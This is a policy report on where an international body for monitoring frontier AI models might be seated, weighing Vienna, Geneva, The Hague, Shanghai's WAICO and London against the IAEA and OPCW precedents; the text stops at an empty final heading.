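# Choosing a host city for an international AI body: what the IAEA in Vienna and the OPCW in The Hague show

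## What a seat is, and the AI body now under discussion

An international organization's seat is the city where it has its headquarters, and governments compete to host one. On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They and twenty other leaders asked the members of the United Nations to explore an international institution for frontier AI models, meaning the most capable models at a given time. The institution does not exist yet, but governments began competing to host it that autumn. Austria offered Vienna in October. Geneva is the main rival, and a separate AI organization led by China is already based in Shanghai.

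States have not agreed to create the institution that Stubb and Støre have in mind. It has no treaty, budget or name, so this report calls it the "AI monitoring body". It could be a new UN agency, an independent organization with its own treaty and members, or an extra task for an existing organization.

### What the leaders asked for, and who signed

The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before a model's release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organizations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members, in the only request that bears on a seat, to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution able to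 "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model becomes dangerous enough to call for a response.

The call is worded cautiously, and some press coverage made it sound firmer than it is. The Swiss financial site cash.ch, in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks, but the leaders wrote neither. An institution that "enables" verification might send out its own inspectors, or it might only agree on test methods, accredit national institutes to run the tests and pass the results between governments. As the Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the call is not a binding regulation, sets up no agency and does not specify the thresholds. The organizers also did not ask for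 a pause or slowdown in AI development, and the Greek technology outlet InfoCom reported that this was deliberate.

At launch the call had 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to the Finnish presidency in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The numbers differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The group included Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and the Nordic and Baltic governments other than Sweden and Lithuania. It also extended beyond Europe, with signatories from Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. Austria and Switzerland, whose cities are now the leading candidates, did not sign at launch.

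The United States and China were not on it either. Britain, France, Italy and Poland also stayed out, but the American and Chinese absences matter far more. Companies from those two countries build most of the frontier models, so a verification body without them would have little to verify. According to InfoCom, Stubb told *Politico* that he wants to build enough momentum for both to join, and he thinks some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. In November he again said that governments will have to coordinate and that the EU, the United States and China will eventually have to cooperate, as the Finnish outlet ETN reported in *Stubb uskoo Suomen nousevan tekoälyinfran suurvallaksi* (2026). The United States and China therefore probably have something close to a veto over the choice of city, even from outside the initiative, and a city that either finds unacceptable is a poor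 choice however many signatories like it.

The follow-up meeting took place online on 28 October. Leaders from 31 countries took part, the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul reported in *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, drawing on the Norwegian government's website. The term "leaders" is loose, since Romania sent its foreign minister. Romania had not signed at launch, and attending is not the same as endorsing, so the figure shows how far interest had spread, not how many countries had signed. Other leaders can still endorse the call.

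Støre and Stubb closed the meeting with a joint statement. Støre reported a consensus that governments cannot ignore the warnings about AI's risks. The meeting produced a plan for further study, which is still far from a draft treaty. Experts from the interested states will study how to make the use of AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Some of this work may happen in thematic groups, to which the Romanian minister offered his country's expertise, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026).

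### Why the form is still open

Stubb has said he would personally prefer a new institution within the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he left the form open, InfoCom reported, so that the initiative would not fail because of some governments' reservations about the UN. Støre made the same comparison when he spoke to the Norwegian outlet VG, according to Anews. He also wants the G7 and the G20 to do more, because he considers the UN's remit broad and the two smaller groups more focused.

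Other governments favour different approaches. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call on the day of its launch and repeated its request for an institution. After EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, European Council President António Costa named the G7, the G20 and the UN as places to pursue AI safety but did not choose between them, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

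France has started a separate initiative. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron secured support from governments and seven companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, for a text on independent evaluation and incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French communiqué contained no timetable and no sanctions. Finland also supports the text. Britain, which took part in the Paris meeting, plans to make AI a leading priority of its G20 presidency in 2027. Three days after the meeting, its AI minister and his Norwegian counterpart agreed to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce each other. The Cabinet Office published this commitment in its *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

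Another proposal is for a forum, potentially led by the US, that would set global standards for advanced models. AI executives and heads of state discussed it at the G7 summit in June 2026. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested the idea.

The choice of forum affects the choice of city. The G7 and the G20 have no permanent staff or headquarters, and the country holding the presidency hosts their meetings. If either group takes on the AI work, candidate cities may go years without a headquarters to bid for.

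Some critics think the effort is a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organization in Berlin, told the press that negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years, during which the companies can carry on as before. He would rather see the EU and the US government enforce existing laws, with prison terms or fines in the billions for those responsible. Past negotiations partly support his point about timing. Governments negotiated the ban on chemical weapons for more than a decade before they signed it in 1993, and its inspection agency started work only in 1997. The IAEA took less time, starting less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. But states can enforce existing law and also build an institution, and his objection is not about where that institution should sit if they do build it.

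### The two usual models

The International Atomic Energy Agency has worked from Vienna since 1957. It helps states use nuclear technology for energy, medicine and farming, and it checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state first signs an agreement to declare its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then visit the sites, measure and count the material, install seals and cameras, and take samples. Analysts compare the results with the declaration. If the figures do not match and the state cannot explain why, the matter goes to the agency's governing board, which can report the state to the UN Security Council. Politicians cite this model for AI because it combines a promise of benefits with a system of checks, for a technology that has both civilian and military uses. The model fits less well in one important respect, because an AI monitoring body would have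 to begin with the leading powers. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognized nuclear powers accept inspection only of what they choose to offer.

In that respect the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is the closer parallel. It opened in The Hague in 1997 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons for every member, including the United States and China. Member states declare their weapons stocks and the plants that make or use certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction of the declared stockpiles, which ended in 2023, and they still make routine visits to commercial chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, though none has done so. The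 industrial inspections are the most relevant to AI because frontier models belong to private companies, and the OPCW has long experience inspecting private plants while protecting the owners' trade secrets. The IAEA and the OPCW are both inspection agencies whose own staff check on site whether states keep a treaty's rules.

### The terms

States can name an organization's *seat* in its founding treaty, as the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention did with The Hague, or leave the choice to its members, as the founders of the IAEA did. The IAEA's members chose Vienna once the agency's statute was in force. The *host state* is the country where the seat is located, so Austria for the IAEA. A host is usually also a member, which puts it in the odd position of hosting an organization that inspects it. But membership isn't required. Switzerland hosted the UN's European office in Geneva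 for decades before it joined the UN in 2002.

The host and the organization then sign a *headquarters agreement*, a treaty covering matters such as immunities, entry rights, taxes and premises. The IAEA and Austria signed theirs in December 1957. Without one, the host's police, courts and tax office could treat the organization much like any other organization in the country.

The permanent staff make up the *secretariat*. At the OPCW this is called the Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors and answers to a director-general. Member states direct the staff through a full conference, which meets rarely, and a smaller *governing board*, which meets often. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 member states and the OPCW's Executive Council has 41.

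Because the board meets often, states want diplomats nearby. A *permanent mission* is the office that a member state accredits to an organization at its seat. The United States has a mission in Vienna for the IAEA and the other international organizations there, separate from its embassy to Austria. Smaller states often cannot afford a second office and use their embassy for both jobs, which is common at the OPCW. A state with no diplomats in the city has to follow the board from a distance, which is one reason poorer countries care where a seat goes.

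### Three jobs, and what each needs from a host

People who talk of "an IAEA for AI" may mean quite different organizations. An AI monitoring body could assess the science, set standards and bring states together, or carry out inspections. The call covers setting standards and bringing states together. It also covers some or all of the inspection role, depending on how one reads "enable verification".

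The UN has already given the first job to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, on the day of the call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Guterres invited outside experts, including those at AI companies and safety institutes, to engage with the panel. This kind of work requires little from a host city. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change runs a small secretariat in Geneva while its authors stay at their universities around the world, and an AI panel could do the same from almost any city with decent flights and easy visas.

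Setting standards and convening states require more of the host, which has to admit delegates from every member state, including those it is on bad terms with, and have room for them. Geneva showed that it can do this on a large scale in July 2026, when the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew representatives of more than 170 countries, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. A yearly conference can move from city to city, but an emergency meeting can't, because states may have only days to convene when a model crosses a threshold. Having diplomats in town already helps a great deal, which favours cities where most governments keep permanent missions.

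Inspection is the most demanding of the three jobs. The body would employ nationals of rival powers, who would handle commercial secrets and perhaps details of dangerous capabilities. Its host would have to let them come and go without interference, keep its own police and intelligence services out of the building, and help keep out other countries' services. The inspected states would also have to believe that the host was doing all this. The histories of the IAEA and the OPCW are the best evidence available for an inspection agency, but they offer fairly little guidance for a purely scientific panel. States need not put all three jobs in the same city.

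The main proposals for the seat differ partly because their supporters expect the body to do different jobs. Some want a neutral city that already hosts inspection agencies, which is the argument behind Austria's offer. Others want a country that builds the technology, so that the body is close to the companies and hosted by a government whose consent it needs. A third group wants a developing country, because rich countries host most existing international bodies and the signatories warned against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

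## The case for a neutral city that already hosts inspectors

Supporters of this view want the AI monitoring body in a small country outside the military alliances, in a city where diplomats and international staff already work. The main candidates are Vienna, which hosts the IAEA and a second nuclear verification body, and Geneva, which has no inspection agency but hosts far more of the diplomacy on AI.

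### Austria's offer

Chancellor Christian Stocker announced on 28 October 2026 that Austria wanted to bring a UN centre for AI to Vienna. Alexander Pröll, his state secretary for digital affairs, presented the proposal to other governments the same day, at the online meeting that Støre and Stubb had called. In *Österreich schlägt Wien als Sitz für UN-KI-Zentrum vor*, Schwarz-Goerlich (2026) reported for Reuters that the Chancellery described a centre where states, scientists and companies would together develop standards for safe and trustworthy AI. According to the government text in 5min.at's *Österreich will KI-Zentrum der Vereinten Nationen nach Wien holen*, the centre could supply technical expertise on evaluating AI models, on standards and on confidence-building measures, which are steps such as exchanging information that make rivals less suspicious of each other.

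That list does not include inspection. The Chancellery cited the IAEA and the nuclear-test-ban organization, the CTBTO, as proof of Vienna's expertise in overseeing sensitive technologies. Some news outlets read this as a description of the centre. Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance*, for instance, said that the centre could become an oversight and testing authority similar to the IAEA, which goes further than the government's wording. A centre that evaluates models and drafts standards needs laboratories and meeting rooms more than a host experienced in protecting inspectors, so the comparison with the IAEA is an argument for a bigger institution than the one Austria has proposed so far.

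The CTBTO in Vienna is less well known than the IAEA but may be the more useful comparison. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The organization is therefore still a preparatory commission and cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. It runs a worldwide network of stations that detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces. It sends the data to its member states, which judge for themselves whether a signal came from a nuclear test. An AI body that "enables" verification without employing inspectors could work similarly, collecting test results and incident reports and leaving governments to judge them.

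The Austrian government also points out that Vienna is one of four UN headquarters cities, with New York, Geneva and Nairobi, and the only one in the European Union. Austria will sit on the UN Security Council in 2027 and 2028, and Stocker's government wants to use the seat to press for rules on AI weapons. Foreign Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger wants those rules to be binding, so that machines do not decide who lives and who dies. Pressing for such rules could irritate the large military powers whose consent Austria needs to host the AI body. But the IAEA stayed in Vienna even after Austria helped lead the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which every nuclear-armed state rejected.

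Austria plans to talk to partner countries and UN bodies over the coming months, finish a concept for the centre's mandate, structure and funding in 2027, and then submit it to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose 2027 session is scheduled for New York. The government has not said how large the centre would be or who would pay for it, according to Krone's *Chancellor Wants to Bring UN AI Center to Vienna*. UN members also disagree about whether they need a new body, according to Vindobona, and some would rather expand existing ones. Austria is therefore bidding to host an institution that it hopes to help design, and it can shape the concept around what Vienna does well.

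The best-known supporter of the plan is Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has since warned about AI's dangers. He met Stocker and Pröll in Vienna on the day of the announcement and called the initiative "an important contribution" to international cooperation on AI safety. He also said he welcomes every serious effort of this kind. The remarks Vindobona quoted do not compare Vienna with any other city, so his support helps the case for an institution more than Austria's bid to host it.

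### Geneva's claim

As of December 2026, Switzerland does not seem to have answered Austria with an offer of its own, and it may see no reason to hurry. When it recently bid for another UN-linked secretariat, it waited until the institution existed. Swissinfo's *Geneva bids to host new global anti-pollution body* reported that Swiss officials announced that bid at the opening of the first meeting of a new scientific panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, which already had 127 members. The competitor was Kenya, which hosts the UN Environment Programme. The Swiss officials pointed to the related secretariats in Geneva and the city's 185 permanent missions, and Switzerland could make nearly the same case for hosting an AI body.

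Geneva is the seat of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for telecommunications. Companies take part in the ITU's work alongside governments, which is useful experience for a body that would have to deal with private AI developers. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought more than 3,000 participants to the city in July 2026, according to Kurir's *Austrija pokrenula inicijativu*. Austrian State Secretary Pröll attended, as photographs in the Austrian Chancellery's *Staatssekretär Pröll in Genf* (2026) show.

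Geneva will host the global AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The summit series is held outside the UN and began in Britain in 2023, followed by meetings in South Korea, France and India. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that President Guy Parmelin announced the choice in New Delhi, where he called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism". The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle-physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to prepare the summit. PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists the summit's aims as promoting AI as a driver of innovation and creating the conditions for trustworthy development.

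Even the Austrian press treats Geneva as the favourite. Krone wrote that Geneva has the lead on AI, and Vindobona wrote that Switzerland has the reputation of being the more popular and trustworthy location, but did not say who holds that view. The two big meetings in Geneva show only that the city can receive the world's governments for a few days. The next Global Dialogue will be in New York, and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. Only the ITU gives Geneva a permanent institution with a role in AI.

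The Swiss government's ambitions are also limited. To save money, it has given up on a meeting of heads of state and government and is inviting ministers to the summit instead, Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* reported. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said in July that international governance of AI is good if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). But in a joint motion, members of all six groups in the lower house of parliament argued that being a good host is not enough and asked for more resources and an explicit goal of verifiable results, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Rösti's caution may put off governments that want strict control of frontier models, but it could also reassure an American administration that dislikes regulation, which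 might help Geneva more.

If the AI body becomes a UN agency, diplomats in New York will probably choose its host city, so Swiss and Austrian campaigners will have to win them over there. *The future of International Geneva lies in New York* (Burkhalter, 2026) describes Geneva as the "engine room" of the multilateral system, dependent on political decisions made at UN headquarters.

### The Netherlands and other small states

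The Hague already hosts the OPCW's inspectors, but the Netherlands is not neutral, since it belongs to NATO. The Dutch government also does not appear to have offered to host an AI body. Government.nl's *Dutch Government Launches International AI Strategy* (2026) summarizes its foreign policy on AI under three lines of action: diplomacy in Brussels and worldwide, coalitions with like-minded countries, and stronger European AI capacity. Hosting an institution is not among them. Before the UN meetings in September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten also called for a European coalition to move faster on international rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026). At home, his government is looking into a national AI safety institute, as IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) reported. The Netherlands could still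 bid to host the body, but a country that wants to lead like-minded states would find it hard to present itself as neutral.

Competition for international organizations in general is much wider. Swiss officials say about 20 countries are trying to draw agencies or their staff away from Geneva while budgets are tight, according to a Financial Times article that Swissinfo published as *Rival cities vie to ‘poach’ international organisations from Geneva* (2026). The officials named Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, among others. Spain is promoting Valencia as a centre for digitalization and data. These governments are pursuing existing agencies and posts, but any of them could seek to host the AI body once it takes shape.

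### Whether neutrality brings rivals to the table

Advocates of Vienna and Geneva tend to treat three separate claims as one: that rivals will attend because the host is neutral, that an experienced host already has the necessary laws and buildings, and that neighbouring agencies pass on their skills. Each claim could be true without the others, and they do not support the same city.

Governments are reluctant to send officials to a rival's territory, where the host can refuse visas or turn the visit into a political concession. Rivals have met in neutral cities before. In *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, Komaitis (2026) recalls that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in 1985, during a dangerous phase of the Cold War. They resolved little, but he argues that the meeting showed that rivals can start talking before they trust each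 other. He was writing about the July dialogue, not a permanent seat. A closer precedent for AI is the first talks between the American and Chinese governments on the technology's risks, held in Geneva in May 2024.

Critics reply that neither country is as neutral as it was in 1985. Austria joined the EU in 1995 and applies its sanctions. Switzerland is not a member, but it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Later that year Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying the Swiss were no longer neutral. American and Russian negotiators opened talks about the war in Riyadh in February 2025. Austria and Switzerland have also moved closer to each other on defence, and Vindobona's *Latest News* (2026) reports that their leaders discussed more cooperation in January 2026.

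Austria's campaign makes this problem worse. Around 2020, Marianna Bonechi, a business consultant in Silicon Valley, argued in *Why Should The International Agency For AI be Established in Vienna* that Austria's position as an "EU country yet politically neutral" made it uniquely suitable, and she insisted that China had to be part of the effort. Stocker's government now makes both points, but they appeal to different audiences. An EU seat is attractive to the European governments that signed the call, while officials in Washington have long complained about EU rules for American technology companies, and Beijing has its own disputes with the EU over technology and trade. Geneva has the advantage here because Switzerland is outside the EU.

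The best reply to the critics is that delegates need a host that will let them in, and Austria has done so despite sanctions. EU travel bans include an exception for states that must admit people because they host an international organization. Austria used it in February 2023 to issue visas to Russian members of parliament under EU sanctions for a Vienna meeting of the parliamentary assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Other delegations protested, but the Austrian foreign ministry cited its duties as host. Less than three months earlier, Poland, a NATO member, had refused to admit Russia's foreign minister to an OSCE meeting in Łódź. Russia has also kept its place at the IAEA throughout the war in Ukraine.

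That record counts in Austria's favour, but it has more to do with a host's legal duties than with neutrality. North Macedonia belongs to NATO too, and it let the same Russian minister attend the OSCE's meeting in Skopje in 2023. The United States and China also matter more here than Russia, and they held trade talks in Geneva in May 2025 before moving on to London, Stockholm and Madrid, all capitals of NATO members. In 1992, governments chose The Hague over Vienna and Geneva as the base for chemical weapons inspectors. Neutrality probably helps a candidate a little, mostly by giving other governments one less reason to object, but there is little evidence that the two leading AI powers would insist on it.

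### Immunities, buildings and missions

An experienced host saves a new organization time. Austria and Switzerland have negotiated headquarters agreements for decades, and their officials know how to register foreign staff, exempt them from taxes and keep the local police out of protected buildings. Vienna and Geneva also have conference centres with interpreters and security staff. A government with no hosting experience would have to pass laws, find premises and train civil servants before the first inspector could arrive.

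An international body needs diplomats as well as buildings, and diplomats are harder to provide. About 185 countries have permanent missions in Geneva, according to government figures that Swissinfo cites, and roughly 450 international organizations and NGOs are based there. A state that already pays for a mission there can add AI to a diplomat's duties. That saving matters most to small and poor countries, so it partly answers the complaint that rich countries host everything. Beatrice Ferrari, who directs international affairs for the canton of Geneva, said that six more countries had opened missions in the past two years, including Belize and some Pacific island states.

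Geneva's present troubles show the limits of clustering. The World Health Organization has proposed moving some headquarters functions to Lyon, and the International Labour Organization is shifting some staff to Turin, though both are keeping their seats in Geneva. Swiss officials, who have an obvious interest in discouraging such moves, say the savings are smaller than people think because agencies lose shared facilities and have to rebuild their networks elsewhere. These partial moves suggest that a cluster is more valuable for meetings between states than for office work. That would help Geneva's case for hosting standard-setting and emergency meetings, but it would not settle where evaluators or inspectors should work.

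A sceptic could add that any wealthy host can acquire all this within a few years. Vienna had no comparable agency when the IAEA's members picked it in October 1957. Geneva's position may also be weakening. Goel, Nilkanth and Singh (2025) concluded in *AI Governance Beyond 2025* that Geneva keeps its moral legitimacy but is becoming less central as New York and Riyadh gain influence. This is thin evidence, because they were master's students in Geneva who relied on three interviews and published material. The better reply to the sceptic is that a body in Vienna or Geneva could start sooner, in borrowed offices and under familiar legal terms. The signatories fear that AI is developing faster than governments can respond, so this would be a real advantage in the first few years, though a small one for an institution that may last for generations.

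### Whether inspection skills carry over

The argument that neighbouring agencies would teach a new body how to inspect applies only to Vienna. Diplomats in Geneva negotiated both the chemical weapons ban and the nuclear-test ban, but governments put the organizations that implement them in other cities. In Vienna, experienced staff could change employers without moving their families, and a new inspectorate could borrow trainers and procedures from the IAEA.

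Nuclear inspectors check physical material, which makes their methods hard to apply to AI. Uranium and plutonium have mass and are hard to produce, and a missing quantity shows up in the accounts. A frontier model is a set of computer files that someone can copy without removing anything from the original. Seals and cameras do little to show what a model can do. Its dangerous abilities appear only when someone tests for them, and the tests have to change as models improve.

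The IAEA's technical and organizational experience could both still be useful. Developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialized chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. If states agreed to limit or declare that hardware, inspectors could count chips, seal equipment and compare a site with its declaration, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material. The IAEA also knows how to employ nationals of hostile states on one team, guard confidential information, negotiate access with a reluctant government and write findings that a divided board can act on. A new agency could take years to learn these things on its own.

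It is less clear that the new agency would need to be in the same city as the IAEA. The OPCW built its inspectorate in The Hague, with no other inspection agency in the city, and an AI body anywhere could hire people from Vienna. AI specialists would also be harder to hire than nuclear inspectors. Goel and colleagues reported a widespread lack of in-house AI expertise across UN agencies, which is a problem for Geneva as much as for Vienna. Many of the specialists who know how to test frontier models work for companies and national safety institutes, and few of them are in either city.

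### Hosts without frontier developers

Neither Austria nor Switzerland has a company that builds frontier models. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot in China as the leaders in the field. Bonechi recalled asking the investor Kai-Fu Lee in 2019 where Europe stood in AI and being told "nowhere". Peter Steinberger, the Austrian creator of the well-known AI agent project OpenClaw and the other guest at Stocker's meeting with Hinton, has worked for OpenAI since February. A body in Vienna would have few local experts to recruit and would be far from the companies whose models it evaluates.

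Austria's history suggests that a host country does not need a domestic industry in the technology being overseen. It has hosted the IAEA since 1957, although its voters rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum and it has never operated a nuclear power station. The absence of a domestic industry can even help, because the host has no companies of its own to shield from scrutiny. Switzerland has a much stronger pool of AI specialists than Austria. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have research offices in Zurich, and the country's two federal institutes of technology helped release an open language model in 2025. However, Zurich is nearly three hours from Geneva by train.

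The nuclear comparison is weakest on recruitment. In 1957 governments ran most of the important nuclear laboratories and could lend their scientists to Vienna. Today most people with inside knowledge of frontier models work for private companies, on pay that an international organization could hardly match. Their governments cannot simply send them abroad.

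## The case for a country that builds the technology

The recruitment problem is a good reason to look beyond neutral cities. Some people would rather put the AI monitoring body in a country that builds frontier models, because the specialists and computing power are already there. Testing a frontier model takes many of the expensive chips that companies use to run it, and a host with large data centres could set some aside. Engineers could join the body for a year or two without moving house, and a government that expects to profit from AI can afford the building and the first years of work.

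The political part of the argument is stronger. AI companies answer first to their own governments, and Austria cannot make OpenAI or DeepSeek hand over a model. A country with leading developers can require testing by law and press a company that stalls. Its government would also be embarrassed if a body it hosted failed.

China has gone furthest in acting on this view. It founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the China-led body in Shanghai.

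### How Shanghai got its organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). TASS later reported that he had warned that AI could become the preserve of a handful of countries and companies. The choice of Shanghai as host was still tentative, and Fudan University describes it as a "preliminary consideration". The reason for considering it was already clear, as officials told China Daily that they hoped to use China's advantage in AI, and Shanghai's in particular, to encourage cooperation. They also wanted the members to gradually form international standards for governing AI.

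President Xi Jinping took the idea to the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn. Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no other country announced it would join until the following summer. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists UN Secretary-General António Guterres among the guests.

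Guterres called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres's presence lent the organization prestige, but Caixin Global (2026) noted that it is an independent body outside the UN system.

The whole process took less than a year, which supports the claim that a powerful host can set up an organization quickly. The process was quick partly because one government designed the organization, chose the city and invited the others to sign. The agreement also requires little of its members.

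### The terms of the agreement

The agreement names Shanghai as the headquarters, so the members never voted on rival cities. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, it creates only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects its own chairperson, taking fair geographical distribution into account, but the agreement doesn't define the chairperson's powers. There is no smaller governing board like those at the IAEA and the OPCW, though the Council can set up subsidiary bodies.

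Members decide by consensus. If every effort to reach it fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. By November, 38 states had signed. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of them could carry a decision if everyone present voted. (Magliveras gives a figure of 13 votes for the original 29 members, but on the same assumption it should be 14.) He describes no veto or extra votes for China, so on paper the host has the same voting power as any other member.

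Money may give China more influence than votes do. Members will pay annual contributions based on their class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for post, and the Council can also consider their level of development. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn income from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organization's purposes. That safeguard matters because donors greatly influence an international organization's mission, according to a discussion of how to fund a global AI body in Lawfare, an American site on law and security. China is the obvious donor because most of WAICO's members are much poorer. Allowing company money would be awkward in an agency that had to judge those companies' models.

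WAICO will not judge them, at least under its present functions. Magliveras lists these as matching members' needs with what others can supply, training people, aligning strategies and technical standards, supporting open-source AI, promoting global governance and working with other organizations. All of these concern civilian AI, and none involves inspecting a company, testing a model or checking a government's declaration. One of WAICO's purposes is to address the risks of AI, but it has no evident way to find out whether a member is creating them.

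WAICO could therefore do some of the standard-setting and convening that Stubb and Støre have in mind, but not the verification. It is also a poor test of whether a country that builds AI should host an international AI body. The Shanghai organization may well attract money and engineers, but it will not show how China would treat foreign inspectors who wanted to examine a Chinese model.

### Who joined, and what has happened since

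The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Serbia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July, by Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经).

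SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, names 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It counts 16 in Asia (where it includes Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's land and people. The population estimate is high, since the 37 countries have about two-fifths of the world's people. China alone accounts for more than a third of the members' combined population.

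No member of the G7 or the EU had signed, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. India, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not on SESEC's list either. More than a hundred countries and international organizations sent officials to the conference that opened the day after the signing, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so China can attract many more participants to a conference than it can persuade to sign.

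The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved it on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, published in 北京日报 as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The state-run Economic Daily (经济日报) justified the speed in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), arguing that governance could not wait while AI advanced quickly and developing countries remained badly under-represented. The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

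It is unclear whether the agreement is now in force. The Russian business site Klerk, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November as the date for both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it. The date probably refers to the decree, because no third government appears to have announced a ratification. Magliveras worries that with only three members, two would make a quorum and the organization could become a bilateral arrangement. This worry is reasonable because China and Russia are the first two known to have approved the treaty, but it will fade if the other signatories follow within a year or so.

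### London's attempt in 2023

Britain had a similar idea before China did. In June 2023 British newspapers reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak would suggest London to President Biden as the base for a global AI regulator, loosely modelled on the IAEA. A few days after their meeting in Washington, Sunak told a technology conference that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He could point to Google DeepMind's London headquarters and to promises from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give British researchers early access to their models.

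Sunak got a summit but no regulator. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests frontier models from American companies, largely by agreement with them, and provides the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety. But it is a British government body, and the United States announced its own institute the week of the summit. Several other countries followed.

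London's experience partly supports the case. Britain had developers and skilled staff, and it got access to the companies within months and without a treaty. But it did not persuade other governments to put a shared authority on its territory. Once the United States could test models at home, it had little reason to send that work to London. Britain's standing as a builder also depended partly on DeepMind, which belongs to an American company.

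### Other countries with AI industries

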